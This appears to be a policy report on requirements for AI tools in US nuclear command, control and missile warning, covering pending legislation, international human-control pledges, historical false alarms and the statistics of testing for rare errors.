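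The act for fiscal year 2026 mainly concerns buying AI faster and using it more widely. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* highlights commercial off-the-shelf purchases and virtual environments for AI work. The act also told the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models across the department. Nuclear programs could find this assessment useful, but it was not designed around them.

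### Three texts before Congress

The act for fiscal year 2027 might go further, but it has not passed. The House approved its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. On 14 July, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, voting 50 to 46 on a motion that needed 60 votes, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Negotiators were still working on a final text on 28 November, when Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026) urged them to examine it more closely.

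The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June contains the most relevant rules. It would prohibit the use of AI to make any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Covered systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic used to select targets. The shrinking test office would have to ensure that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, and are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

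That ban comes from S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. Her bill would also stop the Pentagon from deploying a "high-consequence" AI application until a very senior official confirmed in writing that it met a list of conditions. These include:

- realistic developmental and operational testing, under adversarial conditions where feasible;
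- documented failure modes, limitations and assumptions;
- procedures for overriding the system and for carrying on without it;
- logs good enough for an investigation, and monitoring after deployment.

It is unclear whether a nuclear warning tool would count as high-consequence. The definition in section 2 includes "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", but only if the defence secretary designates that use under section 3. The nuclear entry in section 3's list of compulsory designations covers only selecting targets and executing a launch or detonation, both of which section 6 bans. A warning tool might qualify under another entry, on intelligence fusion in support of lethal targeting, or the secretary could choose to designate it. Adding nuclear warning tools to the compulsory list would settle the question.

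The bill's explanation clause is weaker than its testing clause. It would require giving the accountable decision-maker the information needed to understand the basis for significant outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible". If nobody can explain a model's outputs, the clause requires nothing. A stricter version would make the explanation a condition of use, so a developer who could not provide one would have to choose a simpler model or a narrower task.

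Sen. Adam Schiff's S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, went to the same U.S. Senate committee on 8 June. Most of it applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so its design and testing rules would probably not cover a stand-alone warning tool, which Directive 3000.09 also does not cover. Cleared personnel would have to be able to audit the weapons' technologies and data sources and, "to the greatest extent possible", explain them. Operators would have to receive timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data behind an output. Such feedback would also be useful in a warning centre, given Neuman's concern about corrupted data. Testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation, so the most important test for a tool used under time pressure would be optional.

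Section 5 of the HALO Act would order the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles. Its drafters evidently thought the Pentagon still lacked such requirements six years after adopting the principles.

Neither senator's bill had become law by late November. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless their provisions survive in the final defence act. The Arms Control Association traces most of the committee's text to a different bill, from Sens. Chris Coons and Jack Reed. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes another, which Sen. Elissa Slotkin introduced in March to stop AI from authorising nuclear launches. Legislators from both parties sought a similar ban in 2023.

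### What governments mean by human control

Human control of nuclear weapons has wide support, but governments have promised different things. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrow promise when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not mention warning software, testing or verification.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, so the pledge also covers what happens before a decision. The US Nuclear Posture Review of that year used nearly the same words. The HALO Act would turn this commitment into law by prohibiting the use of AI to remove a human from the chain of decision-making for such actions. Unlike the bill's design rules, this prohibition would apply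 to any AI the department uses.

The word "informing" extends the wider promise to warning assessments and intelligence summaries, and so to tools that the surety rules leave out. But nobody has defined a critical action or said what the human must be able to do. A warning officer who clicks "confirm" on a fused score is involved, but whether that officer controls anything depends on having time, a separate source of information and the authority to disagree. An evaluator could test for each of these.

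Other international texts are broader but add little detail. Countries that endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul supported human control and involvement in nuclear use, but China did not endorse it. Neither the United States nor China signed the text from the next REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, although several nuclear-armed states voted against it. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, originally included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version omits it.

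Britain has the most developed rules outside the United States. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, binds the ministry's staff and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of defence. Teams must manage risks and gather evidence throughout a system's life, and the people concerned must have an appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs. Britain has separately promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons, regardless of any AI in its strategic systems. NATO's 2021 principles include explainability, traceability and reliability, and allies agreed to test AI within well-defined uses. JSP 936 and the NATO principles cover military AI in general. They contain sensible requirements but no numerical standards for nuclear systems, so a British or NATO program office would face much the same problem as an American one.

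Very little is public about how Russia and China test military AI, and even less about nuclear uses. China's statement with the United States is evidence of a political position, but it does not specify who would test a Chinese warning tool or what result the tester would accept. Russia has joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the 2024 statement, but that does not show that Russian engineers test poorly. Foreign governments have no agreed way to check any country's promise of human control.

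### A framework for nuclear AI

The most specific proposal for NC3 comes from a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo. It proposes that five bodies write a common framework for assessing AI risks: STRATCOM, the research agency DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Pentagon's policy office and the office responsible for nuclear deterrence policy and programs. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and STRATCOM would then apply it. DARPA and CDAO would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, either as members or through a subcommittee. The defence and energy departments oversee the arsenal through this council.

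The memo focuses on the hazards of invented content in a model's output, operators' excessive trust, and attacks on the software. It recommends using data like that of the real setting to measure how often a model invents content, since public benchmarks may be a poor guide to classified work. Tests with operators should include people who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Evaluators should also attack the model and its users together to see how both respond. These practical ideas would strengthen the guidebook's general advice, but the memo does not propose a maximum error rate or say who could refuse a tool that performed badly.

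It also gives STRATCOM two roles that may conflict, because STRATCOM wants the tools and would help decide whether they are safe. Since STRATCOM knows best how the tools would work in a crisis, it could instead define realistic test conditions while a separate body ran the tests and signed off on the results, much as in the Air Force's cross-checks.

FAS and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, held a workshop in 2025 that found no government guidance in this area. General testing advice and several bills have since appeared publicly, and classified guidance may exist. The table compares the main texts.

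| Text | Force | Explanation | Testing | Records | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding | Personnel can explain the technology | Reviews before development and fielding | Auditable technology and data | Appropriate judgement over force |
| Section 1638 | Policy in law | None | None | None | Human action in carrying out nuclear orders |
| JSP 936 | Binding in UK defence | Appropriate understanding of outputs | Evidence throughout the system's life | Documented risks | General; a separate nuclear pledge |
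| Department of Defense guidebook | Guidance | Diagnostic methods | Average and worst cases | Model cards, run-time data | Tests of human and AI teams |
| NATO principles | Pledge | Understandable and transparent AI | Within defined uses | Traceability | General responsibility |
| US–China statement | Pledge | None | None | None | Decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Senate committee text | Proposal | Monitoring data for controllers | Realistic, against adaptive adversaries | Target data and logic, incidents | No AI decision to launch |
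| S. 4656 | Proposal | Basis of outputs, if feasible | Realistic, before approval | Logs for investigations | No AI nuclear targeting or launch |
| S. 4697 | Proposal | As far as possible | Realistic, with red teams | Decision logic and operator actions | Informing and executing nuclear decisions |
| Federation of American Scientists memo | Proposal | None specified | Invented content, operators, attacks | None specified | Assessment of human oversight |

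Requirements such as "realistic" and "sufficiently robust" describe what to test but set no threshold for failure, so two honest evaluators could see a tool make the same ten mistakes and disagree on whether it passed. A warning tool would need limits on missed attacks, false alarms and the time it takes to get an explanation, all as measurable as DIU's five seconds.

### Cost, delay, secrecy and overlap

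Stricter rules would require money and scarce staff. Adversarial tests need simulations, and tests with operators take warning officers away from their posts. The cut to the operational test office strengthens this objection, because Congress could assign duties that no office has the staff to perform. But the number of tools that feed directly into nuclear decisions should be small, and the most demanding tests need not cover all office software. If the Pentagon lacks the money or staff to test a new warning tool, it can keep using the present one.

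Delay is a more serious problem for software that changes often. The HALO Act would require a new review whenever a change to a covered weapon's algorithms made it materially different from the approved version. A similar rule for warning tools could delay fixing a dangerous fault. A program office could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which urgent fixes may go in after a short set of tests, and by keeping the old version ready. Gillibrand's bill has an emergency exception only for notifying Congress, so testing would still have to come before operation. The department would normally notify Congress at least 15 days before a new category of high-consequence tool entered operation, but in extraordinary circumstances could do so up to 48 hours afterwards.

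Secrecy limits who can check these systems. A detailed report on a warning tool's failures would show adversaries how to fool it, which rules out full publication. This supports using cleared evaluators and protecting their results, as the surety cross-checks already do, but it does not justify letting the developer test alone. The Pentagon could publish its testing method and the type of evidence it requires while keeping the scenarios, data and scores classified. Foreign governments would learn something about American standards, though they would have to take compliance on trust.

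Under the published rules, no office has the job of setting the pass mark for a nuclear warning tool. The last objection is that the Pentagon already has enough reviewers. CDAO handles AI assurance, the operational test office examines finished systems, and the Safety Center covers weapon software. Overlap is a fair complaint about organisation, and adding CDAO and DARPA to the Nuclear Weapons Council could produce another meeting and no better evidence. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the council can create or abolish subcommittees as needed, which limits the administrative burden. The Pentagon could also have an existing body set the pass mark, provided that body did not build or operate the tool.

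## Setting the error rate a warning tool must meet

Testing whether a warning tool is reliable enough requires first setting a limit on how often it may be wrong. The record of existing warning systems is a sensible place to start, because investigators worked out the causes of several false alarms in detail.

### What has gone wrong before

American officers assess missile warnings in up to three rounds of conference calls. Duty officers hold the first, a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third, a missile attack conference, would include the president. After a run of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater published the official counts in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

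| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Some alarms began when a sensor detected a real object. On 5 October 1960 a radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles, and officials later concluded that it had detected the moon rising over Norway, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook an old rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, for a missile from a submarine. Col. William Odom, a White House military assistant, took the call at four in the morning and later said it made him wonder how to use the "four or five minutes" that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In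 March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four real missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one of them might have been heading for an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

The best-known Soviet case, in September 1983, also had a natural cause. By the usual account, sunlight reflecting off high clouds led a satellite system to report five missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Ground radars later detected no missiles.

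The false alarm of 9 November 1979 started while NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Radar sites reported no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. After a four-month inquiry, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

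In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip caused false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. On 3 June the displays at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2 missiles and soon 200. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because their data took another route. Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted in a memo to President Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), that a software fix installed after this alarm had failed to stop the same fault from recurring three days later.

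Officers at the command posts realised within minutes that the June data was false. Hart and Goldwater list the clues the officers used. The satellites and radars, some of which fed the command posts directly, showed no launches. The numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack (at one point a display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed). Different command posts also saw different numbers. A tool that merged all the data and sent every post the same assessment could remove all of these clues.

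A limit on errors has to cover the whole path from sensor to screen. A better classifier might have prevented the alarms set off by the moon and the old rocket, but not those caused by the chip, which corrupted messages after the computers had finished their analysis. It might even have been more likely to mistake the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, since the simulation was designed to resemble an attack. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that equipment faults produced false data perhaps two or three times a year, although nobody had kept records before June 1980. In 1985 GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that NORAD had fixed some causes of false reports but that the reports "have not stopped".

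During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while the November one began shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

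### How believable an alarm is

A hypothetical tool sorts 1,000 ambiguous events a year into attacks and harmless events. This workload is plausible, since the 1979 figures include 78 conferences on possible threats and 1,544 routine ones. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, it is one in a million for each event. Nobody can measure this base rate, so anyone using the calculation has to assume one and state that it is an assumption.

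Suppose also that the tool has a sensitivity of 0.99, meaning that it reports 99% of real attacks as attacks. Its false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000, meaning that it reports one in every 10,000 harmless events as an attack. At that rate, it gives one false alarm every ten years on average. The tool looks very good compared with the 18 months that the senators covered, when officers held a threat assessment conference about every four and a half months and none of them concerned an attack.

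How far should an officer believe one of its alarms? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

Chance that an alarm is real = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the figures above, the result is about 1%. Over a thousand years under the same conditions, the tool would examine a million events, of which on average one would be an attack. The tool would almost certainly detect that attack, but it would also raise about 100 false alarms. A contractor could truthfully say that the tool classifies 99.99% of harmless events correctly, even though about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

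For rare events, the credibility of an alarm depends far more on the false-positive rate than on sensitivity. Even if the tool caught every attack, an alarm would still have only about a 1% chance of being real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 in 100,000 would raise that chance to about 9%, and the rate would have to fall to 1 in a million for an alarm to be as likely real as false.

### The same alarm in a crisis

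Now suppose a confrontation raises the chance that each event is an attack to 1 in 1,000. At the usual pace of about 19 events a week, that is roughly a 4% chance of attack over a two-week crisis. With the same error rates, an alarm from the tool now has about a 91% chance of being real.

False alarms are therefore most dangerous in a crisis. An officer who understands the figures has good reason to doubt an alarm in peacetime but to believe one in a crisis, when about one alarm in eleven will still be false and the officer can't tell which from the alarm itself. The chance of a false alarm during a two-week crisis is only about 1 in 260, but if one occurs, sound reasoning will lead the people judging it to the wrong conclusion.

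The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that officers doubted the November 1979 warning from the start, partly because tensions with the Soviet Union were low. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, argued that officials might have been jumpier if tensions had been serious or if the Soviets had tested a missile at the same time. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) recounts that radars had already produced a series of false warnings during one such tense period, when they reported missiles from Cuba during the 1962 crisis.

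The calculation may also overstate the tool's reliability, because it assumes that a crisis changes only the chance of attack. Adversaries might also disperse their forces, hold exercises or jam sensors, and events that the tool has rarely seen could become common. If the false-positive rate rose tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 91% to about 50%. An officer who still trusted the peacetime test results would be much too confident in the alarm. The requirement should therefore set a separate false-positive limit for crisis conditions, because a rate measured in quiet years is not enough.

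False alarms can also provoke the other side. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond to it. The National Security Archive reports that a US defence official would not rule out a chain reaction.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose the hypothetical tool uses only data from the heat-sensing satellites, and the ground radars are a separate system with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Officers treat an event as an attack only if both systems report an attack.

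If the two systems are independent, so that a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely, their false-positive rates can be multiplied to give a combined rate of 1 in 10 million. In peacetime, the chance that an alarm is real then rises from 1% with the first system alone to about 91% when both systems raise it, even though the second system produces false alarms ten times as often as the first.

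This improvement depends heavily on the two systems producing false alarms independently. Suppose that 1% of the satellite tool's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the radar system, such as a software error in a component that both use. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards that were supposed to fail independently. The table shows how quickly the benefit disappears.

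| What must report an attack | Share of false alarms with a common cause | Average time between false alarms | Chance that a peacetime alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite tool alone | – | 10 years | 1% |
| Both systems | None | 10,000 years | 91% |
| Both systems | 1% | About 900 years | 47% |
| Both systems | 10% | About 100 years | 9% |
| Both systems | All | 10 years | 1% |

A test team could easily overlook a 1% overlap. The satellite tool would produce about one false alarm in a decade of operation, which is too few to estimate what share of its false alarms the radar also raises. Rowan points out that some correlations may appear only when a system is under severe outside stress, which for a warning system could be a crisis.

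AI that fuses the two streams can introduce a new common cause of error, because officers no longer see the sensors independently, even if the sensors themselves still are independent. If the fusion software wrongly reports an attack in one harmless event per million, the chance that an alarm is real falls from 91% to 47%, however good the sensors are. Keeping most of the benefit of two sensors would require software that makes such errors in fewer than 1 in 10 million events. A learned model could also weaken the check in a way that no component test would reveal. For example, if its training data contained few cases in which the satellite and radar disagreed, it might learn to rely on the satellite and give the radar little weight.

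Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. After that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare data directly from the sensors with NORAD's data. A program office could require a similar check on a fusion tool by keeping a direct feed from each sensor on a separate display, with software that shares no code or training data with the fusion model. The tool could still save time by lining up tracks and pointing out disagreements, but it should not be officers' only source of radar data.

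Even fully independent sensors may confirm that a missile exists without showing whether it is part of an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet missiles were real, and any number of working sensors would have detected them. The doubt was about where the missiles were going and why. Two sensors can detect a missile independently and still lead officers to the same wrong conclusion that it is part of an attack, so the 91% applies only if the sensors can tell the harmless events apart from an attack.

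### How warhead designers set their limits

The United States has set numerical limits for a related danger, the accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon. The first attempt, a 1957 report, was crude. It is often attributed to Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of a weapon's safety engineering, but Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* shows that it came from a military body, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project. The report took its figures from a 1955 Army study. The Army had looked at American disasters over the previous fifty years, worked out how large a nuclear explosion would do similar damage, and inferred that the country could survive accidental explosions at the same rate. The limits ranged from 1 in 100,000 a year for weapons above ten megatons to 1 in 20 a year for the smallest, of 0.1 to 1 kiloton.

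Hellman found the arithmetic careless. He calculated that if natural disasters killed about 500 Americans a year, the limit for the largest weapons made sense only if a single accident would kill 50 million people. The 1957 report itself described the comparison as doubtful, because people treat an earthquake as unavoidable but would blame the military for a nuclear accident.

Still, the method rightly starts with the harm a country will tolerate. Hellman applied it to an all-out nuclear war that would kill 100 million Americans and got a limit of 1 in 200,000 a year. He does not necessarily accept the premise, but a government that did could work back to a requirement for a tool. If there were one false alarm a decade, no more than 1 in 20,000 false alarms could be allowed to lead to war. If false alarms were rarer, less would depend on how operators respond to them. With the two independent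 sensors, the limit would be 1 in 20, and with the 1% common cause, about 1 in 220.

In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, set the limits that designers still use. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces his letter. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed:

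- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal conditions;
- one in a million for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions, such as a fire or crash.

The second limit assumes that the accident has already happened, so designers cannot meet it by arguing that crashes are rare. For a warning tool, the equivalent would be a limit on errors given that a crisis has begun. The Walske criteria also cleared up confusion about units. Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that earlier figures often did not make clear whether they applied to one weapon or all of them, and to a year or a lifetime. "One in 10,000" is just as ambiguous for a warning tool, because it could mean per event, per sensor reading or per year.

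### Why one in a billion is believable for a warhead

Nobody has tested a warhead a billion times, and Wolfgang writes that even a failure rate of one in a million is almost impossible to verify, because it would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the weapons programme would ever produce. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, says that engineers cannot "test-in" safety and must design it in.

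Designers make accidental detonation very unlikely by combining several modest barriers. Metal enclosures and special switches isolate the parts that could cause a detonation from stray electrical energy. The switches open only to a complex signal that is extremely unlikely to arise by accident. If a fire gets hot enough to threaten the barriers, a component the weapon needs to detonate melts first, which disables the weapon. If the barriers are independent and each fails once in a thousand times, two will both fail once in a million times, and three will all fail once in a billion. Testing can support the one-in-a-thousand rate for each barrier, and multiplying those rates gives the combined figure.

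As with warning sensors, multiplying the barriers' failure rates works only if the barriers fail independently. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. According to Weaver, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three, and a single switch prevented a detonation. Multiplying the four failure rates would have badly underestimated the risk, because one event defeated most of the safeguards together. Sandia's engineers later burned and crushed components and found that circuit boards and wires did not behave as they had assumed. They then relied on barriers whose behaviour follows from basic physics, such as the melting point of a metal.

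Weaver suggests that command and control could also use more fail-safe features, provided that they do not block legitimate messages. Before June 1980, NORAD's routine message was an attack report filled with zeros, so a single bad chip could turn it into a warning. NORAD then switched to a different format for routine messages, which made an attack report much harder to produce by accident, like the special signal that opens a warhead's switches. A warning tool could likewise send its alarms in a format unlike any of its routine outputs.

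Most of the reasoning behind warhead safety does not carry over to advice from a warning tool. A broken warhead is safe if it cannot explode, but a broken warning tool has no equally safe state, since staying silent may mean missing an attack. The tool could withdraw its assessment and show officers the raw sensor data when it detects a fault, but that does not help when it gives a wrong assessment with high confidence. A warhead's weak component melts at a known temperature whatever caused the fire, but no comparable physical law determines how a neural network will respond to an unfamiliar input. An adversary can also design inputs to fool it. Three models that each err once in a thousand times may all make the same mistake on the same strange event, particularly if their developers trained them on similar data, so there would be little justification for multiplying their error rates and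 claiming that their combined advice errs once in a billion times.

A program office can therefore follow the warhead designers' careful approach to units, conditions and separate barriers, but it should multiply error rates only where it can explain why the failures are unrelated. Multiplying them is fairly well justified for a heat-sensing satellite and a radar, but poorly justified for two models from the same supplier.

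### Missed attacks against false alarms

Tightening one of the two error limits usually makes the other harder to meet. Hart and Goldwater called it a "continuing problem" to make the system sensitive enough to catch every launch without overloading it with irrelevant signals. In the two-sensor example, requiring both systems to report an attack gives one false alarm in 10,000 years if their false alarms are independent, but raises the share of missed attacks from 1% to about 2%. If officers instead acted on a report from either of the same two systems, they would miss only 1 attack in 10,000 (assuming that the misses are also independent) but would face about one false alarm a year.

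Decision theory gives a rule for choosing between them. If a wrong response to a false alarm would be ten times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, leaders should respond only when an attack is at least 91% likely. If failing to respond would be ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 9%. In the example, a single alarm during a crisis puts the probability of an attack almost exactly at the 91% threshold, so a small change in any assumption would reverse the decision. How much worse one error is than the other depends on how a government weighs the lives it would lose in an attack against those it would take by mistake, so engineering cannot determine the ratio.

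The acceptable error rate also depends on the response the warning would trigger. SAC started its bombers' engines on ambiguous data because this did little harm and was easy to reverse, while delay could have meant losing the aircraft. A launch order would do great harm and be hard to reverse. One alarm threshold cannot suit both actions, so a tool should have at least two, with a much stricter limit on false alarms for anything presented as confirmation of an attack.

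Nuclear policy also affects how serious a late or missed warning is. A country that can retaliate with submarines after a first strike may lose land-based missiles if a warning comes late, but it can still respond. If a country plans to launch before enemy missiles land, missing the first minutes of an attack matters much more, and its officers will want a sensitive tool. According to the National Security Archive, Blair argues that safeguards weakened once American planners adopted launch under attack in the late 1970s, because they no longer had to wait for such firm confirmation.

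Some governments might not want the lowest possible error rate, because extra risk could make their threats more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and members of the public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia made different kinds of threat. In some of their experiments, people found nuclear threats more credible or more effective when an automated system would carry them out, although the results were inconsistent. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such systems.

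Political leaders should therefore choose the tolerable harm and the thresholds for action, and should see the assumptions behind the numbers. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the job of judging whether an attack is under way separate from the job of responding. The same logic applies to setting the limits, since a command that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to prefer early alarms. For the hypothetical tool and its radar partner, the engineers could then receive limits such as these:

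- in peacetime and crisis conditions alike, the satellite tool reports no more than 1 in 10,000 harmless events as attacks;
- it misses no more than 1 in 100 attacks of each type that the requirement lists;
- no more than 1% of its false alarms coincide with a false alarm from the radar system for any common reason;
- any software that merges the two streams adds no more than one false alarm in 10 million events.

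## What testing can prove about rare failures

The hypothetical satellite tool must not report more than 1 in 10,000 harmless events as attacks. Evaluators could check this by running it on harmless events and counting the false alarms. If they count none, they can say only how high the rate could plausibly be. They can't conclude that it is zero, because a tool that errs occasionally will often get through a short test by luck.

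### The arithmetic of a clean test

Call the false-positive rate p. The tool handles one harmless event correctly with probability 1 − p, so it handles n independent events correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators usually rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The boundary is where:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than this, n trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. The probability that the tool is good enough also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test, so passing the test does not by itself make that probability 95%.

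The table applies this rule to a workload of 1,000 ambiguous events a year, almost all of them harmless. One false alarm during the test raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Clean events needed | Years of operation | Events needed with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (satellite tool) | 30,000 | 30 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3,000 | 4.7 million |
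| 1 in 10 million (fusion software) | 30 million | 30,000 | 47 million |

A tool has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, would have only about a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 events without a false alarm. Evaluators should therefore decide before the test how many more events they will run if a false alarm occurs, so that a developer can't keep testing until the tool happens to pass.

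The same arithmetic applies to missed attacks. If the tool detects all 59 of 59 simulated attacks, evaluators can claim a sensitivity above 95%. To claim 99%, they need 299 detections out of 299, or 472 out of 473. Since the requirement sets the 99% level for each type of attack, they would need nearly 3,000 simulated attacks to cover ten types. These claims hold only for attacks like the simulated ones, and replaying one scenario 299 times with slightly different noise would not count as 299 trials.

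### Results from aircraft and power stations

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same for every input and that testers look only at inputs and outputs. If the chance varied over time, they would need even more testing.

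Fixing faults as they appear in testing does not help enough, because reliability improves more and more slowly. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the test records of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

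A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers cannot fix the software and resume counting where they stopped. The problem is worse for neural networks, because repairing one usually means retraining it, which has unpredictable effects.

Developers also cannot solve the problem by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, but these shared failures could make the system hundreds of times less reliable than the testers had calculated.

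Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. They calculate that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could support the one-in-a-billion figure. The satellite tool is closer to this case than to a flight computer. At a tenth of a second per event, it could process 30,000 recorded events in 50 minutes. But evaluators would have to find 30,000 representative events that were known to be harmless and that the developer had not used for training.

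The same difficulty has become more important as computers have grown faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests feasible, but they point out that doubt then shifts to the equipment that generates the inputs and to the oracle, meaning whatever decides whether each answer is right. If a simulator draws clouds incorrectly, three million simulated clouds will not show how the tool handles real ones.

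They also reject the idea that their work set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's defence laboratory, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A missile classifier with plenty of recorded launches might qualify, but software that judges whether a country is under nuclear attack almost certainly wouldn't.

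Britain's nuclear power industry avoided relying on unprovable figures. Under guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite from the early 1990s, safety engineers could never assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed better protection, its designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. The satellite tool's limit of 1 in 10,000 is no stricter than the British figure, but the fusion software's limit is a thousand times stricter, so a program office following the British rule could not rely on that software alone.

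### What prior evidence can add

Tests are rarely the only evidence of a system's reliability. The developer may have a good record, the code may be simple, or engineers may have proved some of its properties. Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with test results. An assessor uses the other evidence to set a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as test results come in.

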